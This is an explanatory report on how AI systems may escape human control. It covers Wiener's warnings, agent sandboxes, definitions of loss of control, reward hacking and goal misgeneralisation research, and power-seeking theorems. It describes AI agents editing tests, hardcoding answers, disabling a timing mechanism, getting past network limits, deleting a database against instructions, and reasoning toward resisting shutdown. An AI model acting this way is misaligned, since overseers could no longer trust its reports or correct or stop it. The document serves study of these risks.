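# AI Systems That May Escape Human Control and Cause Cascading Harm

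## The concern and where it comes from

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. Scientists have discussed the possibility since the late 1940s. It became a practical question once companies began deploying software that carries out long tasks without a person approving each step. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned in 2024 that humanity has summoned "drones, chatbots and other algorithmic spirits" that may escape our control and unleash a flood of consequences.

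The spirits and the flood come from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a ballad that Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wrote in 1797. While a sorcerer is out, his apprentice uses a spell he has overheard to make an old broom carry water from the river for a bath. When the tub is full, he tells the broom to stop, but he has forgotten the magic word that turns it back into an ordinary broom, so it keeps fetching water and the floor floods. He splits it with an axe, but both halves get up and fetch water, and the house floods twice as fast. Then the sorcerer comes home and stops them with a few words.

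The apprentice tells the broom what to do but not when to stop, and he starts it before making sure that he can stop it. Using the axe is a different sort of mistake. It is an emergency measure that looks reasonable to a frightened person who does not understand the mechanism, but it doubles the problem. The broom never disobeys the spell or turns against the boy. Harari himself is dissatisfied with the fable, partly because its ending leaves people waiting for a sorcerer to rescue them, and with AI there is no sorcerer.

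### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener applied the poem to computers before Harari did. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he drafted an article for the *New York Times*, which the paper never ran. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he predicted there that machines would do what people ask of them "and not what we ought to ask them to do". *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in the journal *Science*, gave his full argument for why a machine that follows instructions can still be dangerous.

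Wiener began by attacking the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its maker put into it, using a checkers program as evidence. Such a program scores each legal move by a weighted sum of features of the resulting position, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest score. The learning version also paused between moves or games to work out which weights would have fitted the games it had won and lost, then continued with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours, he reported, the program could beat the person who had written it. The programmer had chosen the features and the learning rule but could no longer foresee how the program would play.

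Wiener's second point was that people may be too slow to correct a fast machine. People steer by feedback: they act, look at the result and correct. He compared an operator who lacks timely information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his legs are. When a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". An off switch is therefore of little use unless someone learns in time that it is needed. Wiener illustrated this with the sorcerer's apprentice, who would have drowned if he had needed to look up the right charm in his master's library.

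His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machine can ruin him without working at superhuman speed, because he finds out too late what it is doing.

Wiener concluded from these two points that if people cannot interfere effectively once the machine is running, they must give it the right purpose at the outset, the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He applied this to nuclear war, where a machine would have to be trained on war games because no one could train it on real experience. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study of such systems, treats Wiener's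 passage as an early statement of what researchers now call the alignment problem, and adds that an incomplete goal does the most damage in situations the designers never considered. Misalignment means a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intended.

Wiener returned to the poem a few years later in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book with a preface dated 1963. He compared automation to the magic of folk tales, which grants exactly what a person asked for and ignores what the person meant. He also wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-regulating car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. Engineers of the time trusted "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, as when a failing pump empties itself instead of exploding. Wiener accepted these devices against dangers that engineers already understood, but thought them of very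 little value against dangers that nobody had recognised. In both of his retellings of the poem, the apprentice runs out of time. Wiener leaves out the axe, with which Goethe's apprentice intervenes and makes things worse.

The most direct reply came from Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program that Wiener had used as evidence. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote in *Science* in September 1960 (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments drafted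 for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained in one draft of people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

Much of Samuel's argument is sound. By 1981 computers had brought large benefits and no catastrophe of the kind Wiener feared. Samuel's complaint about blame is also fair, and Wiener shared it. *God and Golem* describes officials who hide behind a device to escape responsibility for a terrible decision. Samuel could also quote a 1952 paper in which Wiener had attributed the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

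Yet the bottle factory meets every condition that Samuel laid down. The machine did only what followed from its owner's intention, and the owner still went bankrupt. The difficulty is with "subsidiary intentions", because a step can follow correctly from a goal and still be one that the programmer would have forbidden, had it come to mind. Tracing the step back to a human being may settle who is responsible, but it does not help anyone notice the step in time. Samuel also assumes that a programmer specifies the rules by which a machine gets from its goal to its actions. His own program departed from that assumption a little, since it set its own weights, and the systems now in use depart from it much further.

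### Tools, models and agents

In *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, Harari argues that AI differs from earlier inventions because it is an agent rather than a tool. People decide which books a printing press prints and which city an atomic bomb destroys, but an AI system can reach a decision that no person has made. Harari therefore worries about AI bureaucrats that nobody can shut down as well as about weapons. The distinction between agents and tools is less sharp than he suggests. A thermostat switches on the heating without a person's approval, but few people would call it an agent, because it has one response to one measurement. A system's agency depends on how many different actions it can take and how far it selects among them without a person's approval. The term algorithmic agent covers any software or robotic system that chooses and carries out actions towards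 a goal in this way.

Most of today's software agents run on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions. Engineers feed it text and have it predict the next fragment of a word, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the correct fragment more probable. Later, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to results that people or automatic checks scored highly. The engineers choose the data, the scoring and the procedure, but nobody writes rules for what the finished model should do in each case, and the engineers cannot simply read the numbers to see how it will behave. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

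A chatbot is a language model that takes in a message and returns text, and a person decides what to do with that text. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) defines AI agents as software that performs tasks independently on a user's behalf. Unlike a chatbot, an agent plans, uses tools, opens files and keeps a memory, according to United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom*.

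An AI agent is a model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a list of permitted tools for tasks such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The model produces text that names a tool and specifies how to use it. The program executes the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message that the work is done or the program reaches a limit. A model that could previously only recommend deleting a folder can therefore delete it, and hundreds of further steps may follow before anyone checks.

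Developers therefore often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The sandbox is commonly a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer with its own files and little or no connection to the internet. If an agent wipes a virtual machine's disk, it destroys only a copy. But the isolation is seldom complete. A realistic task may require the agent to download software or contact a program that grades its work, and each such connection is a possible way out. In 2026, agents in training and testing at OpenAI got past network restrictions and into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026).

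Drones run a comparable loop with cameras and motors in place of files and commands. Drones described as "autonomous" differ in which functions run without a person. Many keep their height and follow a route by themselves while a pilot decides everything else. Some can also home in on a target that the operator has marked, even after the radio link fails. In a smaller group, the software searches an area, selects a target without a person's involvement, and attacks it.

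### What counts as losing control

Writers use "loss of control" to mean different things. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, defines it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as people's inability to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" AI that acts on its own. Because of the word "reliably", the definition includes cases where people lose control briefly and then recover it. It also includes cases where people lack control without knowing it, because the system happens to do nothing harmful while they could not have stopped it.

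The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, uses a stricter definition. Its 2025 edition limits "loss of control" to cases in which general-purpose AI operates outside anyone's control and people have "no clear path to regaining control". A system that people can switch off once they notice the problem does not qualify, however much damage it has already done.

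*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, shows why the choice of definition matters. It discusses a coding system that erased a company's live database despite instructions not to change anything. This could count as a loss of control under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose wording is close to the UN panel's. It could not count under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the people in charge easily regained control. Two officials relying on different texts could therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether loss of control has ever happened.

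Their proposed remedy is to speak of degrees. They place each event on two scales. Severity is the number of people affected and how badly the event affects them. Persistence is the difficulty of interrupting the harm, and it has two parts: preventing the system from taking further unintended actions, and halting the harmful process it has already set in motion. Goethe's poem contains both. Stopping the broom is one task, and dealing with the water already running through the house is another. The two scales yield three degrees:

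- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and of the greatest possible severity, as in human extinction.

To find out where the literature falls on these scales, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 of the 40 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Four of these ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four described a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people. They then converted each cost to a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula

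score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

so that a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control lies at $1.4 billion, or a score of about 62. They took it from a threshold that the US government set in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance and adjusted it for inflation.

The categories are useful, but the numbers behind them support few conclusions. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or one that is mild but almost impossible to end. The cheapest of the twelve scenarios costs about $30 billion, too much to count as a deviation, the lowest category. The imagined cases therefore cluster at the upper end of the scale, while the erased database, a well-known real case, is only a deviation. The central dispute is whether anything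 connects the two.

The rest of this report uses "loss of control" in the UN panel's broad sense, with the three degrees marking how far each case goes. The broad sense has the drawback of putting an erased database and the end of humanity under one heading. The narrow sense is worse for anyone who wants to learn from experience, because no case counts as evidence until recovery is already in doubt.

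### The argument in five steps

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, names three conditions under which people might lose control of an AI system: it has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. Harari's flood of consequences requires two more conditions. The combined argument is as follows.

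1. **An unwanted goal.** An algorithmic agent comes to pursue something that its makers or users did not intend, either because they described their aim badly or because training produced a different one.
2. **The capability to pursue it.** The agent is able to plan and carry out the necessary actions, including ones that nobody foresaw.
3. **An environment that lets it.** The agent has access to tools, networks, passwords or weapons through which it can act on that goal, and no barrier holds.
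4. **Spread to other systems.** The effects pass from the first system to others that depend on it or resemble it, across companies and perhaps across borders.
5. **Failure to intervene in time.** People do not notice, do not understand what they see, cannot stop the process, or try something that makes it worse.

The first three steps are enough to cause a deviation. Larger harm generally requires the fourth or fifth step, and loss of control in the strict sense requires a failure to intervene that nobody can ever correct. None of the steps requires the machine to be conscious or hostile.

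The need for all five steps to occur makes the outcome less likely, but by less than a simple calculation suggests. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, all five would occur about 3 per cent of the time (one half multiplied by itself five times). However, the steps are not independent, since a more capable agent is also more likely to find a gap in its environment and harder for people to monitor. Companies also run agents an enormous number of times. If a single run had one chance in 10,000 of passing through every step, 100,000 runs would produce about ten such events on average. These figures are only illustrations. The UN panel declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and no one else has a measurement that would settle either question.

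The first step is also worded too narrowly. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from what they call pure malfunctions, in which a system fails without pursuing any goal of its own. They expect such malfunctions to occur occasionally even if researchers solve the alignment problem. Samuel had set malfunctions aside as infrequent. That was reasonable for a machine that played checkers, where a fault meant losing a game, but it is much less reasonable for software with access to a power grid.

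So people can lose control by accident, even if the machine doesn't resist. The broom does not hide the magic word, and the bottle factory would stop as soon as its owner pulled the lever. Some researchers argue that capable systems will tend to resist being stopped. This is a separate claim, with its own theory and experiments. If it is true, the fifth step is considerably more likely, but people could still lose control by accident if it is false.

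## How a system comes to pursue the wrong goal

A machine can get its goal from rules that a programmer writes, a reward signal during training, human ratings, or a prompt, which is the set of written instructions a user gives to a finished model. Most of today's agents get goals from several of these sources, because a company trains the model with rewards and ratings and its customers then add prompts. Whatever the source, people can rarely measure or write down everything they want, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for the real aim.

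### Four ways to set a goal

A programmer who writes the goal directly gives the machine a formula for comparing its options, like the weighted sum in Samuel's checkers program. The formula contains only what the programmer thought to include. Wiener's bottle factory failed because its rule left out sales.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score, called the reward. Engineers can use this method for tasks they could not perform themselves, as long as they can score the result.

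The score a system is trained to maximize may still be the wrong one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people who play it try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose.

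No simple formula can score a helpful tone or a clear explanation, so developers also train language models on human ratings. They show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better. They then train a second network on these choices to predict which output a person would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. The language model is thus trained to maximize predicted approval, which differs from what people want whenever a bad answer looks good to the rater.

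*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested how trained models behave when a customer can rate them. A model acted as a customer-service agent, with instructions to end each conversation by sending the customer a link for rating its performance. The study measured how much more often the model left out the link when the customer was angry than when the customer was friendly.

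In another of the study's tests, the prompt set a sales quota. The model had to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but there were too few valid sales to meet the quota. It could reach the quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as one that belonged to a colleague. Whoever sets a quota assumes that only valid sales will count, but the number doesn't include that condition. Every leading model in the study exploited such loopholes at least some of the time in most of the eight settings, five of which had nothing to do with programming.

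### Why leaving something out can be so costly

A machine can drain resources from whatever its target omits, which can be much worse than merely neglecting it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this in a model where a person cares about several attributes of the world and a robot's target includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot cannot raise all of them indefinitely. Resources devoted to an omitted attribute contribute nothing to the target, so the robot keeps moving them to the attributes that do, however small the gain.

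A small example shows the effect. Suppose a factory divides 100 hours of labour between production, x, and maintenance, y, so that x + y = 100. The true value to the owner is

V = ln x + ln y,

where ln is the natural logarithm. It rises more and more slowly as a quantity grows, so each extra hour is worth less than the one before, and it falls without limit as a quantity approaches zero. The proxy counts only x.

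| Production (x), also the proxy score | Maintenance (y) | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | −2.3 |

Moving hours from maintenance to production raises both the proxy and the true value until the split is even, so a manager who checked the results at that stage would conclude that the target was a good one. After that, the true value falls while the proxy keeps rising, and someone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. The last step in the table raises the proxy by about 1 per cent but lowers the true value by more than all the earlier declines combined.

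By the theorem, a robot that fully optimises a fixed, incomplete target will eventually push the true value down to or below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either physically impossible or undesirable. Second, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. A law requiring at least 10 hours of maintenance would limit that fall, so the factory's true value could not drop below 6.8 and the mistake would be modest.

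Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this result. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the factory began with 20 hours of production, 50 of maintenance and 30 idle, the robot could put the idle hours into production and raise the true value from 6.9 to 7.8. But it would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is for people to keep revising the target so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or hinder the revision.

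In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion for any fixed target that scores outcomes, including one learned from human ratings. Under their assumptions, a system that acts at random is safe, because extreme outcomes take skill to bring about. A coding agent that made random changes to a power grid's software, for example, would struggle to get even one accepted. But a sufficiently capable system that maximises the target causes a catastrophe unless its designers have supplied an impractical amount of information about what they want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces valuable results, much as the factory gains by stopping at an even split.

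Both proofs assume that a system pursues one unchanging target to the limit, but current agents usually stop when a task ends, and companies often revise their training. Marklund and colleagues themselves write that most known reward hacking is benign and that designers can typically correct the objective. The proofs therefore don't give a probability of disaster, but they do weaken the assumption that a target which has worked well so far will keep working as the system gets better at pursuing it.

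### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

The score in CoastRunners was flawed, but a system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. It happens when pursuing some other goal would have earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour the intended goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed an agent learning the wrong goal in CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When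 they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it.

The two faults call for different checks. An engineer who watched the boat circling in its lagoon could see at once that the score was wrong. In CoinRun, the reward contained no error and the agent's behaviour in training looked perfect. To expose the problem, someone had to think of testing the agent on levels where the coin was not at the end.

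Language models can misgeneralise too. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, a large model, ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluated an expression. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" The examples were equally consistent with the intended rule of asking for whatever was missing and with a rule of always asking something before answering.

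*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) questions how much such demonstrations prove, because they depend on large differences between training and testing, and because nobody can show conclusively that the system had learned a goal at all. The second objection matters less, since Shah and colleagues define the fault by behaviour. It occurs when a system can achieve the intended goal but acts in line with a different one. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong outcome does the same damage whether or not it represents a goal internally. The first objection is stronger, because toy games and arithmetic cannot show how often deployed agents fail in this way.

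The two faults can occur together. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that a finished model receives no reward for its score on an evaluation. If it cheats on one, it probably does so because cheating, or something like it, earned rewards in training and the habit carried over.

### Reward hacking in coding agents

Much of the current evidence comes from programming. Programmers check software with automated tests, which run the code and compare its output with the expected answer. Passing tests is easy to measure, so AI developers reward it in training, and their customers use it to judge the finished work.

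Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks appears to encourage reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each consisting of a model before and after this training. In every pair, the later model exploited its instructions more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others. Part of the difference may reflect ability, because some earlier models were too weak to carry out the more complicated exploits.

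In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating by AI agents without having to judge each case. They took programming tasks from two established collections and altered the tests to contradict the written description. In one version they changed a single expected answer, for example from the 4 implied by the description to 5. In the other they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. They told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone. Since no honest solution could pass the altered tests, they could count every pass as cheating.

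GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 54 per cent of tasks from real software projects when the tests contradicted each other, and on 76 per cent when one answer in the tests had been altered. On short puzzles with one altered answer, it cheated only 2.9 per cent of the time. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote a special case for the exact input in the test, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

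The researchers then let an agent that found an error in the task submit a phrase requesting human intervention, which ended its run. This is a safe stop, which lets an agent end its work or hand it to a person when it cannot do the task within its limits. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 per cent. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. The drop suggests that much of GPT-5's cheating happened because the setup kept returning failed work and offered no acceptable way to give up.

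Stricter instructions also reduced cheating, but by how much depended on the task. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent under strict ones. On the larger software projects, strict instructions lowered the rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

Most real assignments are possible, and there the question is whether passing the tests means that the software works. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each required feature separately. The researchers kept back a second set that combined the same features, as real users would, and added no new requirements. They measured reward hacking as

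gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, though no model's gap was zero. The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the code.

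In the most blatant case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The program that managed the run kept the table instead of the real compiler because the table had the higher visible score.

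Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. This may be poor engineering rather than gaming, and the gap between visible and hidden test scores is not enough to tell which. Either way, a customer who relies on the visible tests would have false confidence in the software. Adding more visible tests shrank the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

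Cheating rates differ widely among newer models. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on impossible puzzles and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7 per cent of them, Opus 5.5 on 2.8 per cent and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7 per cent. On another set of tasks, summarised in *Every Model Cheats* (2026), the newest Claude models had a rate of zero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, had a rate of 13.9 per cent. Cheating also depends on circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested six leading models and found that 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round when told in their instructions that work passing the visible tests counted as accepted.

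Models seem more likely to look for leaked answers when problems are hard. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on unseen problems in an environment that gave them no access to the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find them, for instance by searching a project's history for the published solution, and most of these attempts came on the hardest problems. Gui did not observe the models' training but attributes the behavior to training environments that leaked their answers, which fits the before-and-after comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues.

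Models may be cheating less often. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But the detected rate could also fall because models hide their cheating better, since METR warns that developers who penalise the cheating they detect may teach a model to cheat in ways they miss. Impossible tasks are a useful check because an agent can pass them only by cheating, however well it disguises its method.

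### Whether understanding language is enough

Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no concept of a race, a language model can explain what a race is, why people enter one and why circling in a lagoon would miss the point. One could therefore reasonably object that machines no longer take instructions too literally, and that a system able to understand our words will also understand what we meant by them.

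METR gave o3 the task of writing a fast program for a graphics processor. The model's code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer, and disabled the mechanism that timed it. When METR then asked whether its plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered no in ten out of ten trials. On a different task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 trials when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists and having real-world consequences, although METR concedes that the scenario was somewhat contrived.

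These results have limits. On some other tasks o3 consistently judged its shortcuts acceptable, and it may have treated the evaluations as puzzles that allowed unconventional solutions. Across METR's broader set of tasks, it cheated in only 0.7 per cent of runs. But Ghosh found the same separation in newer models. When asked for a final report, these models disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats that Ghosh examined.

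A model can be able to explain what a user wants and still not do it, because training on test results strengthens whatever behavior passed the tests. Understanding the user's intention can even make it easier to take a shortcut on the tests, because a model has to notice that a test contradicts the task description before it can write a special case for that test. Developers also train models to follow instructions and intentions, and a model's behavior in a given case depends on which training had more influence there.

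The objection is right that understanding helps. Adding one sentence that told Claude Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for tests cut its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 1, whereas no sentence could have corrected the boat. A developer can now correct many faults by explaining what is wrong, without rebuilding the reward. But that sentence, the most effective of the four Ghosh tried, named the shortcut, so its writer had to know about the shortcut already. When nobody has foreseen a shortcut, people still depend on the model to act on an intention they never stated.

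## Why a system might resist being stopped

A wrong goal does limited damage if people can switch the system off in time. Some researchers expect capable machines to resist being switched off, even if nobody builds in a survival instinct, because a machine can't achieve its goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

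### Different goals, the same means

In a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a robot that always takes the actions most likely to win it games of chess. Any action that lets someone turn the robot off would score very low, because it would then win no more games. Copying itself onto other machines and taking resources would score well. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them.

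The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this idea. An instrumental goal is one pursued because it helps with many other goals, as money does for people. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a few instrumental goals serve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. The argument applies to shutdown as follows.

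1. A system has a goal that extends into the future, and it chooses actions by how much they improve the chance of reaching that goal.
2. For a wide range of goals, the chance is better if the system is still running later.
3. The system is capable enough to work this out and to do something about it.
4. Nothing else in its goals outweighs the benefit of staying on.
5. The system will therefore tend to prevent people from switching it off.

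By the same reasoning, a system has a reason to acquire resources and to protect its goal from change. A chess robot will win fewer games of chess if engineers retrain it to play checkers, so it has a reason to block the retraining. Bostrom considers protecting the goal more basic than survival for software, since a program could let itself be deleted if a copy with the same goal kept running. Goal protection is also more troublesome for people than self-preservation, because they may need to correct a faulty goal.

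A modest goal does not necessarily remove the incentive. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check and recheck the count. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

Bostrom acknowledges that an agent may have no reason to gather resources if it faces strong rivals or would have to put in a lot of effort to gain little. An agent may even change its own goal, for instance to convince others that it will keep a promise. Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), denying that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal has not failed to pursue something it wants, because it no longer wants it.

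The argument depends most on its fourth premise. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) that an agent may have many goals. Survival can serve one of them and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. We therefore can't conclude that the agent will resist being stopped without knowing what else it values and how much. The extreme case, in which its resistance is catastrophic for humanity, needs even more support, because such a catastrophe would also wreck most goals that involve people.

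The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the whole fear comes from projecting human ambition onto machines. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* argues that in people, intelligence comes with a desire to dominate rivals because both are products of natural selection, which is competitive. A machine has no such history, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". But Bostrom also separates intelligence from goals, and the only goal of Omohundro's robot is to win at chess. Pinker's point is a reason to doubt that a machine would seek power for its own sake, but not to doubt that it would block its off switch to keep the game from ending.

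Pinker's other argument is against the fourth premise. He holds that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so a machine clever enough to be dangerous would not wreck everything else to achieve one goal. He adds that engineers would test it before giving it control of anything important. The coding agents in the previous section weaken the first claim, because o3 followed its plan even though it could state that the plan went against the user's intention. The second claim depends on whether a system behaves the same way in a test as it does afterwards.

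### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced part of this verbal argument with mathematics. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which the world is in one of a finite number of states and the agent's action, sometimes together with chance, determines the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

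A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run avoids shutdown in the other four. With 99 rooms instead of two, it avoids shutdown in 99 per cent of the possible assignments.

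The theorem extends this counting to larger and less predictable worlds. Shuffling any reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions. If the agent could settle in at least two states other than shutdown, staying on is optimal for more of these functions than shutting down is. In Pac-Man, for example, an immediate death leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of lasting outcomes within reach. Most reward functions would therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

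"Power" in the title means the best result an agent could achieve from a given state, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If each future's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with only one possible future can expect a reward of 1/2, while an agent that can choose the better of two can expect 2/3. Keeping options open is therefore a way of seeking power, and shutdown removes all of an agent's options.

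This result rests on strong assumptions. The agent acts optimally in a finite world it can fully observe. It cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, so it values a reward now no more than one much later. (Turner and colleagues also have a version for agents that prefer earlier rewards, but it requires symmetries that few environments have.) Finally, every shuffled reward function counts equally toward "most." Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good rewards. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense.

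*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the theorem's reliance on counting states. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. By that reasoning, engineers could make machines safe by adding more harmless states. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would see Dreamland as a form of shutdown has conceded that the number of states does not determine what an agent will do.

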